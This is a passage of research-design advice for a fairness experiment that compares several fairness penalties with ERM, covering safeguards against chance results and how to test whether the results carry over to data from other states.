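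The experiment should cover demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and risk parity, each with a range of strengths starting at zero. It should include one task where the rare group has the higher risk under ERM and one where it has the lower risk, because a risk parity penalty moves weight in opposite directions in the two cases. With so many combinations, one will probably beat ERM by chance, so the researcher should decide in advance which comparison counts or confirm the best result on fresh training files. The researcher should also report the share of people who receive a positive label, which would reveal a model that has stopped finding positives.

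The researcher could then test the same models on data from other states without retraining them. If R0 and R1 stay close to their values in the original data, the subsampled result should also hold there. If they change, no reweighting of the original test records by group will predict the error rate, and the developer will need labelled records from the new state.
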